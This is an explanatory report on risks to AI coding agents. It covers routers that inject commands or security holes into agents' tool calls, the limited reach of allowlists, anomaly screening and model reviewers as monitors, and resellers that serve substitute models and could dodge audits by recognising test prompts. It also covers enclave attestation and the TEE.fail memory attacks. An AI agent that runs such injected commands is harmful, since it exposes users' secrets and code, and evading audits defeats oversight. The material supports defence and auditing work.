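The stricter settings also blocked nothing. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent should only read files, but the researchers explain that this restriction is an instruction to the model. The router inserted its command after the model had answered, so the instruction had no effect. Some of the agents could have a language model review risky actions, but the review requests went through the same router. The researchers did not test requiring a person to approve each command, so the study doesn't show how often a careful developer would catch an inserted command.

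Users might not notice the attack from the results. In a test with four language models, the attacks lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. The agent still fixed most of the bugs it would have fixed without the attack, and someone who checked only the repair would have missed the extra command.

Automated tests are only slightly more reassuring. Luo and colleagues had a router add security holes to agents' repairs for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The share of repairs that failed a hidden security check rose from 10.5% to 69%, while the share that passed the project's public tests fell only from about 60% to 52%. The public tests check whether the program works, and a program with security holes can still work.

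Fu and colleagues ran each combination of task and attack only once, and they warn that the rates could differ elsewhere. But their explanation applies to any agent that trusts a router, because the agent has no evidence of what the model originally wrote.

### Defences on the user's side

Alice can put software between the router and her agent to check each tool call. The software can use an allowlist, which lets commands download only from listed websites and install only listed packages. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an allowlist blocked all 1,000 attacks, which all used unlisted websites or packages, and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. The allowlist blocked no attacks when the researchers assumed that the attacker knew about it and put the malicious file on a permitted website.

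The allowlist did worse against Fu and colleagues' more varied attacks, blocking 31% to 44% of them. For example, it can't catch a bug that the router adds to Alice's own code, because the change involves no website or package.

Anomaly screening looks for unusual features in tool calls, such as risky commands or strings of random characters. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it flagged 89% of plainly altered calls but only about half of the swapped packages and conditional attacks. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. If Alice's agent makes 1,000 calls a day and the router alters one, she gets about 67 false alarms a day and will probably stop reading them. With false alarms limited to 1%, the screening caught only 43.5% of plainly altered calls and almost no swapped packages.

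A second language model can review the calls instead. Fu and colleagues connected reviewers directly to the model companies so the router couldn't interfere. The reviewers blocked 39% to 64% of attacks, depending on the model and type of attack. Of the calls they blocked, 9% to 53% were harmless. If Alice can connect a reviewer directly, she may be able to connect her agent directly too, which would remove the need for the review.

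If Alice learns that a router was malicious, a log of every request and response shows her which sessions passed through the router and which passwords she needs to change. The log doesn't prevent attacks. It also can't show which responses the router altered, because it contains only what her agent received.

The allowlist, the screening and the reviewer all check whether a command looks dangerous. None of them can verify that the model wrote it, so a harmful change that looks like ordinary work gets through.

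These defences also can't protect secrets that the agent has already sent. If the agent's request includes a file containing a database password, the router has the password before the model answers, so Alice can't protect it by checking the answer. She can change the password, but she may never learn that it was exposed.

### Responses signed by the model company

The model company has the original response and can sign it. Alice's agent would then check the signature before running any tool call. Liu and colleagues compare this to DKIM, in which the sender's mail service signs an email so the recipient can detect changes made in transit.

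Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c. It uses a signing program at the model company and a checking program on Alice's computer. It doesn't sign the whole response, because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, and this would make the signature fail. Instead, it extracts the parts that determine what the agent does: the tool calls, in order, with all their details, and the reason the model stopped writing. It then signs

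b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, q is the request and c is the part of the response that the agent acts on. κ puts each into a standard form, which H hashes. The hash of c no longer matches if the router changes a command, and the hash of q doesn't match if the router changes Alice's question before forwarding it. The session s and turn t prevent the router from reusing an old response.

A dishonest router could remove the signature and claim that the company doesn't sign its responses. Alice's program therefore needs, in advance, a record that the company signs and a copy of the company's public key. It can get both directly from the company's website, or they can be built in. The router can still withhold a response, but Alice would notice that.

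In tests on widely used router software, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167% to the time the model took to answer.

The researchers supplied the signing program for these tests, but in practice each model company would have to run its own. Nobody else can sign for it, because a router's signature would show only that the response came from the router. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues found no major company that signed its tool calls. Signing would cost little, but a company may see little benefit in making routers safer, especially routers that resell its models in places where it has chosen not to offer them. Xie and colleagues therefore propose AEGIS, a router that forwards traffic inside an enclave and requires nothing new from the model company.

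Signing can also make routers less useful. If the router switches to another company's model during an outage, the check fails unless Alice's program also has that company's key. *AEX* (2026) proposes a more flexible design, in which routers that the user explicitly trusts may change requests and responses but must leave a record the user can check.

If a web page has misled the model, the company will still sign the harmful command. sign-c also leaves the explanation unsigned, so a router could add a sentence telling Alice to run a command herself.

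Signatures don't hide secrets either, so sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the messages between Alice's computer and the model company. The router then sees only what it needs to forward them, such as the model's name. Alice would have to trust the company and the program on her computer, but would rely on the router only for delivery. This layer also requires the company to take part.

### Using a router more safely

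The simplest protection is to connect directly to the model company. Alice then has one fewer party to trust, but she loses the single key and the automatic switch during an outage. If she needs a router, she should choose an operator she can hold to a contract and ask whether it sends traffic through other routers.

She should also make her agent ask for her approval before it runs commands, though she could easily miss one wrong letter in a package's name. Running the agent in a sandbox limits what a bad command can reach, but a security hole in the finished code will still be there when the code is used outside the sandbox.

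Alice needs to protect her secrets before the agent sends anything. She can keep passwords out of the files the agent reads, and use keys that have few permissions and expire soon. If she has doubts about a router, she should replace every key that has passed through it.

A company can also run its own router, which removes the outside operator but puts the keys for all its model accounts in one place. In March 2026, attackers published two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for running a router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, made public that August, that let any logged-in user send the company's keys to a server of their choice. The developers have fixed the flaw, but only companies that install the update are protected.

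## Providers that serve a different model from the one they sell

Even without altering tool calls, a router or model host can cheat Alice by answering her agent with a cheaper model than the one she pays for. Her agent receives only text, and since cheaper models also write fluently, fluency doesn't reveal the swap.

An agent's test results may not hold if the provider swaps the model that was tested for another. For example, Alice's company might choose GPT-6.1-Sol because it never gave up its token in AE Studio's experiment. If a router sent the company's requests to GLM-5.3, one of the models that leaked most, the agent could leak secrets that the company thought were safe.

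Even occasional substitution can affect most of an agent's tasks, because one task can take many requests. If a provider diverts 10% of requests at random to a cheaper model and a task takes 30 requests, the chance that the cheaper model handles at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

If model companies signed their responses, a router couldn't pass off another company's answers as theirs. But a signature wouldn't prove which model the company itself had run.

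### Substitution and honest variation

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons a provider might substitute one model for another. A provider might sell Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but run the 70-billion version, which needs far less computing power. It might also send requests to a less busy model at peak times, without meaning to cheat anyone.

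Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They choose its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, and may penalise repetition. Some add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's request. Each choice changes the text the model produces a little.

Many providers also compress models by storing their weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed compression as substitution, but *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes some compressed versions among the legitimate ways to serve a model. For Alice, whether compression counts as substitution depends on what the seller promised and whether her agent still behaves as it did in testing.

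Asking a model what it is does little to reveal a substitution. When Cai and colleagues gave three non-Llama models a system prompt saying they were Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. When asked about their size or compression, models gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time. In earlier work, software that recognises writing styles distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, but it did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish models from their compressed versions.

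### An audit of three resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models in places where the model companies restrict it, without documenting where their own access comes from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of them, which they call A, E and H, testing eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each.

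To identify the models, they used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. It asks a model a set of chosen questions, converts the answers into a numerical profile, and finds the closest profile among 60 known models. Eleven of the 24 offerings (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their profiles were unusually far from the official one. These are the 11 mismatches:

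| Sold as | Reseller | Closest match | Price compared with the official price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A: same; E: 29% lower |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 9% higher |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model | 9% higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | A: about 7 times as high; E: about 28% lower |
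| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering | A: about 38% lower; H: 20% lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older version | About 38% lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 20% lower |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain so many mismatches. Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six services of their own, three of which secretly substituted models. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitution 5% of the time. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest offerings would produce fewer than one mismatch on average. However, resellers may add system prompts or use settings that the researchers' honest services didn't have, which could cause more false flags.

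The tool is less reliable about which model a reseller ran, because it always picks the closest of its 60 models, even if the real one isn't on the list. For example, the GPT-5 sold by A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do much worse. Qwen2.5-7B, only slightly smaller, scored 3% when the researchers tested it.

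Zhang and colleagues point out that a cheap substitute can resemble the advertised model on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B came within two points of GPT-4o-mini on advanced science questions, though it fell 11 points behind on AIME. But providers A and E may have used another strong model missing from the list, or switched between models. Their answers also differed from official GPT-5 answers in a separate statistical test, so the evidence that something had changed is stronger than the evidence that GLM-4-9B was the substitute.

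In four of the mismatches, the tool identified a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller has little reason to substitute. For example, E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for what it called Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the tool identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged $2.50. Either the tool was wrong or E wasn't paying Google's price.

### Accuracy and safety at the resellers

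The largest loss of accuracy came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, it lost 40 to 43 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. A fingerprint check can't detect this, and price didn't predict the loss of accuracy.

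The resellers' answers to harmful requests were sometimes less harmful than the official service's and sometimes more harmful. The researchers disguised the requests to get past the models' safety training, then scored how harmful the answers were. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through reseller A. A company that tests its agent through the official service can't assume the results apply when the agent uses a reseller.

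### The rank-based uniformity test

An auditor with a trusted copy of the advertised model can compare its answers with the provider's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose doing so in five steps:

1. Send an ordinary prompt to the provider and save its one answer.
2. Have the trusted copy answer the same prompt 100 times with the same settings.
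3. Score all 101 answers by how unusual their wording is to the trusted copy.
4. Work out where the provider's answer ranks among the 100 trusted ones.
5. Repeat this for 100 prompts and check whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the provider runs the same model as the trusted copy, its answer is one more draw from that model, so it's equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A different model tends to choose words that are either more or less probable under the trusted copy than the copy's own, so its ranks cluster.

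The score comes from the trusted copy's predictions. At each point in an answer, the copy lists every possible next token from most to least likely. The auditor finds the position of the token that actually appears, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. If an answer has four tokens, in positions 1, 1, 2 and 8, its score is

(ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 2 + ln 8) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69

Suppose the auditor has 10 trusted answers to this prompt instead of 100. Seven have lower scores, one has the same score and two have higher scores. The rank r is

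r = (number lower + U × number equal) ÷ number of trusted answers

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If U is 0.4, then r = (7 + 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.74.

One rank reveals nothing, because an honest provider's answer could land anywhere. The auditor therefore repeats this for n prompts and sorts the ranks from lowest to highest. The Cramér–von Mises test then measures how far they are from even spacing:

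ω² = 1 ÷ (12n) + the sum of [(2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]² for i from 1 to n

Here, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank. With five prompts, two providers might produce these results:

| i | Even spacing | Provider running the advertised model | Provider running another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
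| ω² | | 0.03 | 0.84 |

An honest provider would exceed about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor flags the second provider.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test caught a dishonest provider, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. When the provider secretly added a prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, the average was 86% to 90%. For three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, it was 39% to 64%. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate.

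The researchers also tested commercial providers. The test flagged a small Llama model at two of them, Nebius and Novita, in over 96% of trials. This doesn't show whether the cause was compression, settings or a different model. A trivial difference can also cause an audit to flag a provider. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, and a rival test that compares texts character by character flagged it every time. After they put the space back, that test flagged it 21% of the time.

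### Substituting one request in ten

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it for only some requests. If it diverts 10% of requests to a model that costs a fifth as much to run, it saves 8% of its costs. In an audit of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from the cheaper model. No single answer reveals the substitution, because the advertised model sometimes writes odd answers too. In the rank test, the other 180 ranks are still evenly spread, which hides most of the effect.

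API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for a small group of unusual answers. An honest provider that uses a higher temperature makes all 200 answers slightly less probable under the trusted copy, while a provider that uses a different model for one request in ten makes only about 20 of them less probable. API-TAIL therefore adjusts for any shift in the whole batch before it counts the unusual answers.

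The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gave it. An answer's score at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprise under the copy's predicted distribution at that point. A score near 0 means the answer is typical, while a score of 3 means it is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

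The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, picks the one at which the 200 scores add up closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the auditor runs the trusted copy with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, system prompts and compression. For each combination, they find the count that an honest audit would exceed at most 5% of the time, then use the highest as the limit. In one test of short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7, so an audit raised an alarm if 8 or more answers scored above 3.

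Mei and colleagues simulated dishonest providers by mixing answers from the advertised model with real answers from cheaper or older ones. With 200 answers of up to 400 tokens each, API-TAIL detected the following shares of them:

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
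| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative that is cheaper to run | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Shorter answers contain less evidence. When Mei and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens, detection of the outside provider's previous release fell from 69% to 33% at a substitution rate of 10%. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised detection to 62%.

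Among 26 real offerings classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 3.5% for Qwen and 6.9% for Gemma. A company that audited an honest provider every month at a 3.5% false-alarm rate would have about a 35% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a failed audit before acting on it. Repeating an audit is quick and inexpensive, since each audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

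The rates depend on the auditor anticipating what honest providers do. If the auditor had not counted repetition penalties as a legitimate setting, API-TAIL would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. It did flag a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank test to allow for the same legitimate settings. The adapted test detected none of the simulated providers that replaced 10% of 200 short answers with answers from the previous Qwen release or the cheaper Gemma model. If only one setting were permitted, the rank test could use a lower limit and might catch more of these providers, but it would also flag more honest ones.

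### Providers that recognise a test

A model provider, like a registry, may treat auditors differently from other users. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the advertised model, while sending other queries to a cheaper one. Such a provider would pass any audit that relied on those questions.

The rank test and API-TAIL make this harder because they can use ordinary prompts and send each one only once. But a provider that knows the method might still evade it, for example by sending only the most revealing prompts to the advertised model. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't tested their method against it. API-TAIL almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B's long answers from the developer's platform, although it often detected the same model elsewhere. This suggests that a dishonest provider could also try different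 settings until its substitute passed.

Alice's company could audit answers that its agents have already received in their normal work, so the provider would have no separate test requests to recognise. The company would need to have saved the full prompts. It would also have to work out new limits, because an agent's tool calls look quite different from the conversations, code and mathematics that Mei and colleagues used.

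### Closed models and innocent explanations

Both tests need the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on closed models such as GPT-5. The official service can act as the trusted copy instead. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with official ones on questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. That is too few checks to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also uses reference services and estimates what share of requests a reseller has diverted.

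The auditor then has to trust the model company. If the company quietly replaces the model in its official service, the reference answers change too, and a reseller that passes the change on will still match them. Customers in countries without official access also need someone elsewhere to collect the reference answers.

Even a reliable detection doesn't show why the answers differ. Some tests try to separate the likely causes. One, reported in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged a small change in temperature 8% of the time and a different model 78% of the time. But no test of the text can establish intent. A reseller may have bought access in good faith from a supplier that substituted the model, or may have misconfigured its settings. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but they state that it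 doesn't establish what the operator intended.

Alice's company can change providers without proving intent. It can run its own safety tests through the service its agents will use, so the results apply to whatever model the service actually runs. Resellers change suppliers, so Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few checks daily or every few thousand requests. Between checks, the company still has to trust the provider not to change the model, unless the provider's hardware can attest to which model is running.

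## Hardware that lets a provider process data it cannot read

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated region of the processor where the machine's operator can't read or change what runs. The processor can also sign a statement of which program the enclave is running, called a remote attestation. A distant party, such as Alice's agent, can use this statement to check the program before sending it any data.

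### How a client checks an enclave

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. A processor with an enclave blocks the operating system from accessing a protected program's data, and encrypts that data before storing it in the memory chips. The program works on unencrypted data only inside the processor.

Suppose a service summarises Alice's messages in an enclave. The process works like this:

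1. The operator publishes the program. Reviewers read it and calculate its hash.
2. The operator loads the program into an enclave, and the processor hashes what it has loaded.
3. The program generates a key pair for its connection with Alice.
4. Alice's software sends a random number.
5. The processor signs the hash, the program's public key and the random number, using a private key that the chip maker has certified.
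6. Alice's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the published program's, and confirms that the random number is hers.
7. It encrypts the messages so that only the program in the enclave can read them, then sends them.

If any check fails, Alice's software sends nothing. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation. Signing the program's key stops the operator from showing her one program's attestation and then connecting her to another program.

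Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. A program that copied every message to the operator's log would still get a valid attestation with an accurate hash. Someone therefore has to read the code and confirm that the hash matches it. This is easiest with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Otherwise, reviewers have to study the compiled program, which is much harder to read.

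Customers could also use an enclave to verify which model a provider runs, if the hash covered the model's weights. A company with a closed model wouldn't have to publish the weights. Its customers could compare the hash with the one they saw when they tested the model, and would know if the weights had changed.

### AEGIS: an API router in an enclave

Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS in June 2026 as a router for people who don't trust its operator. A small program on the user's computer checks the router's enclave, and the user's agent sends every request through that program. A relay inside the enclave decrypts the request, opens its own encrypted connection to the model company and forwards the request unchanged. The answer returns the same way.

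The rest of the router stays outside the enclave. This software checks Alice's login, picks one of the operator's accounts with a model company, stores the keys to those accounts and tracks usage. It tells the relay where to send each request, but it can only pick from a list fixed in the relay's code (three entries in the prototype), so it can't send the request to a server of its own. It also can't move Alice to a cheaper model by changing the model name in her request. When the researchers had the outside software name a different model, the relay still forwarded the request as the user had written it.

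All four kinds of router attack, from altered tool calls to copied secrets, worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. They failed because AEGIS is designed to give the operator only encrypted traffic.

The operator still sees a good deal of metadata, including Alice's login, the account and model company that handle each request, the length of the request and the answer, their timing, and the number of tokens. Models send their answers in small pieces, so the size of each encrypted piece shows roughly how long the words in it are. Earlier research reconstructed text from sequences of these sizes. Xie and colleagues point out that a router's operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper, because it handles every connection and can practise on traffic whose contents it knows. Padding the pieces to a standard size would hide their lengths, but AEGIS doesn't do this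 yet.

The protection adds little delay. AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 ms to a small request. The same relay takes 3.7 ms outside an enclave, so the protection itself accounts for 2 ms. By comparison, real model companies took about a second to answer. Large requests take longer because the relay has to encrypt and copy every byte, and a 4 MB request with images would take an extra 183 ms. Checking the enclave adds 12 ms at the start of each session.

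### Reviewing 851 lines

The relay has 851 lines of code in five files. A broader count, applied to both AEGIS and a comparable open-source router, gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the other router. The other router is longer because it also chooses model companies and handles payments inside the enclave. A short program is easier to review, and the operator can change its billing or login software without requiring another review of the relay.

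Xie and colleagues tested whether coding agents could do the review. They planted ten faults, one at a time, each breaking one of AEGIS's security rules. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's address and path, and a fault that let the outside software change the model named in a request. Neither agent reported a fault in the correct version.

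Ten faults are too few to show that an agent is reliable. Even an agent that finds all ten could still miss about a quarter of such faults. A dishonest programmer would also hide a fault more carefully than a researcher testing an agent would. Xie and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the code is reviewable, not as proof that a review would be complete. Alice should also avoid sending the review through the router being reviewed.

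Besides the 851 lines, she relies on the relay's toolkit, base system and compiler, which other projects share. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so she also has to trust Amazon's hardware and the attestations it signs.

A dishonest model company is outside AEGIS's threat model. The company receives Alice's request in readable form and can store it, answer with a cheaper model, or return a harmful command, which the relay would deliver unchanged.

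### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

To hide Alice's data from the company that runs the model, the model has to run on sealed hardware. Apple introduced such a service in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and its *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design. The servers must keep nothing after they answer, give administrators no way to look inside while they run, and make it impractical to single out one person's requests. Outsiders must also be able to verify all this.

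Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's critique of the design, points out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it doesn't train models on users' requests, since a trained model retains some of its training data in its weights.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple's devices to see whether it followed the published design. A request goes through these steps:

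1. The device shows Apple's identity service that it may use Private Cloud Compute, and receives a long-lived token.
2. It uses this token to get a batch of one-time tokens, through a relay that another company runs.
3. It checks the servers' attestations, encrypts the request, attaches a one-time token and sends everything through the relay.
4. A gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

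The relay sees the device's network address but can't read the request, while the server reads the request without seeing the address. Apple and the relay's operator could match the request to the address if they combined their records.

The identity service knows who Alice is when it signs her long-lived token, so it must not be able to recognise that token later. Apple uses a blind signature, which lets a service sign a number without seeing it. The service has a public exponent e, a private exponent d and a public number N. Alice's device multiplies its token m by rᵉ, where r is a random number. The service signs the product, and the device divides the result by r:

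(m × rᵉ)ᵈ ÷ r = mᵈ (mod N)

For example, let N be 33, e be 3 and d be 7. If the token is 5 and r is 2, the service receives 7 and returns 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is the correct signature for 5. When the service later sees 5 and 14, it can't connect them with the 7 and 28 in its records, because a different r would have produced the same 7 from someone else's token.

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but its servers skip some of the checks. The servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times. They also accepted one-time tokens from a different device than the long-lived token, and long-lived tokens whose signature had been erased. These lapses mostly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service. Another finding affects privacy, because each one-time token contains a number derived from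 the device's long-lived token. Anyone with both tokens and one further value could tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that answers a request receives all three, so they would help an attacker who had broken into a server.

The researchers also found no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. This is what Apple promises, but a server that secretly kept copies of the requests without using them would give the same answers.

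Dittmar and colleagues report that Alice's device doesn't tell her when it sends a request to the cloud, and that she can't restrict it to models that run on the device. Summarising an email is enough to trigger a cloud request.

### Outside reviewers and a flaw in approved software

Apple publishes the compiled software for its servers, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run it on a Mac, modify it and check the public log of releases. But Apple has released only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that nobody outside Apple can reproduce the builds.

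Despite this, reviewers have found a serious flaw in darwin-init, the first program to start on a server, which installs other software with full privileges. According to Cyber Security News, the program didn't properly check the file names inside an archive, so a malicious archive could make it write files outside the intended folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, warns that an attacker in a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple has fixed the flaw, but a device that compared hashes would not have detected it, because it was in software that Apple itself had written and released.

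In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres for tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents. The models there build on Google's Gemini technology and run on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips instead of Apple's own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists several extra precautions. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it can add entries to the ledger but not change old ones. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple's devices also accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't install its own.

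Not all of these protections were in place at the start. Apple planned to phase them in over the summer and promised a fuller security guide and access for researchers later in the year.

### Google's and Meta's services

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), nobody other than the user, "including Google", can access the data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system, and its report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), found that it gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data if it decided to.

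The difference comes from who checks the attestations. An Apple device checks the servers itself. For Google's service, Google's central Borg Prime system checks each server and issues a pass. Another internal system holds the private key for users' data and decrypts only for servers with a pass. Alice's phone has the matching public key and relies on these two systems for everything else. If Google made Borg Prime issue a false pass, a modified server could copy her data and her phone would not detect this.

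Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger. As of November 2025, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations but had not yet done so. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, but its review did not cover the AMD enclaves that protect much of it. Its consultants found, among other things, that someone might identify a user under particular conditions by comparing the timing of traffic on both sides of the relay. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many other users would interfere with the comparison.

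Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarise messages that Meta can't otherwise read. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes much the same path as Apple's, with anonymous credentials and an outside relay. The user's phone checks the attestation itself and compares the hash with a ledger that a third party keeps. Meta has continued to revise the design, and the latest version of its technical guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), dates from October 2026.

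Meta commissioned two security reviews, which together found 49 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 of these, eight of them severe. One was that nothing guaranteed an attestation was fresh, so the phone could have accepted an old one. Another was that the servers loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken the hash, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Such files can change what a program does, and on many systems can make it load additional code, but the hash would have stayed the same.

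A less severe problem was that the service could give Alice's phone an encryption key that nobody else had. The service would then know that every request encrypted with that key was hers, even if the relay hid her address. Phones now get these keys from an outside company, which should make it harder for Meta to single anyone out.

CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all of Trail of Bits' findings before releasing the feature. Meta made these mistakes despite being a large company with experienced engineers, so a smaller provider that advertises enclaves but publishes no review has probably made similar ones.

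| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Apple's chips, and now also Intel and NVIDIA chips | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA chips |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's internal systems | The user's device |
| What the company publishes | Compiled software and some source code | Hashes of the server programs | Hashes, in a third party's ledger |
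| Who holds the machines | Apple or Google | Google | Meta |

### Attacks on the memory chips

An enclave's data has to leave the processor whenever the program stores it in memory. The processor encrypts it first, but in the autumn of 2025 researchers published three ways to defeat this encryption by attaching hardware to the memory. Two of the attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. *TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, followed within weeks and works on DDR5, which the newest servers use. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

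The attacker must place a small device between a memory module and its slot and have control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider, and much of it is available second-hand.

The attack exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text. Suppose, to simplify, that a program writes each digit of a secret binary key to the same place. An attacker who sees the encrypted values X, Y, Y, X knows that the digits are either 0110 or 1001. With enough such observations, an attacker can recover a key without breaking the encryption. A processor could prevent this by encrypting the same data differently each time.

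The researchers extracted keys from both Intel and AMD enclaves, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) quotes them as saying that the machines were fully updated. Stealing a signing key is worse than reading one enclave's data, because the attacker can sign an attestation for a program that isn't in an enclave at all, and Alice's software will accept it. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on the processor's enclave. An attacker could run a model without any protection and still pass the check.

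Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Both treat physical attacks as out of scope for their enclaves. That position is reasonable for a company that rents servers and worries about network intruders. It is less helpful to someone who wants protection from the servers' owner, who can open the machines and usually controls the kernel too.

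All three companies' services now depend at least partly on hardware from the families that TEE.fail broke. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on the services, and physically attacking their servers would require an outsider to get into a guarded data centre. But an outsider could buy a similar server, extract its key and use it to imitate an enclave. A service can prevent this by accepting attestations only from machines on a list, and Apple's ledger of Google's machines could serve as that list. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors should also help, because a key from an Intel processor alone wouldn't be enough.

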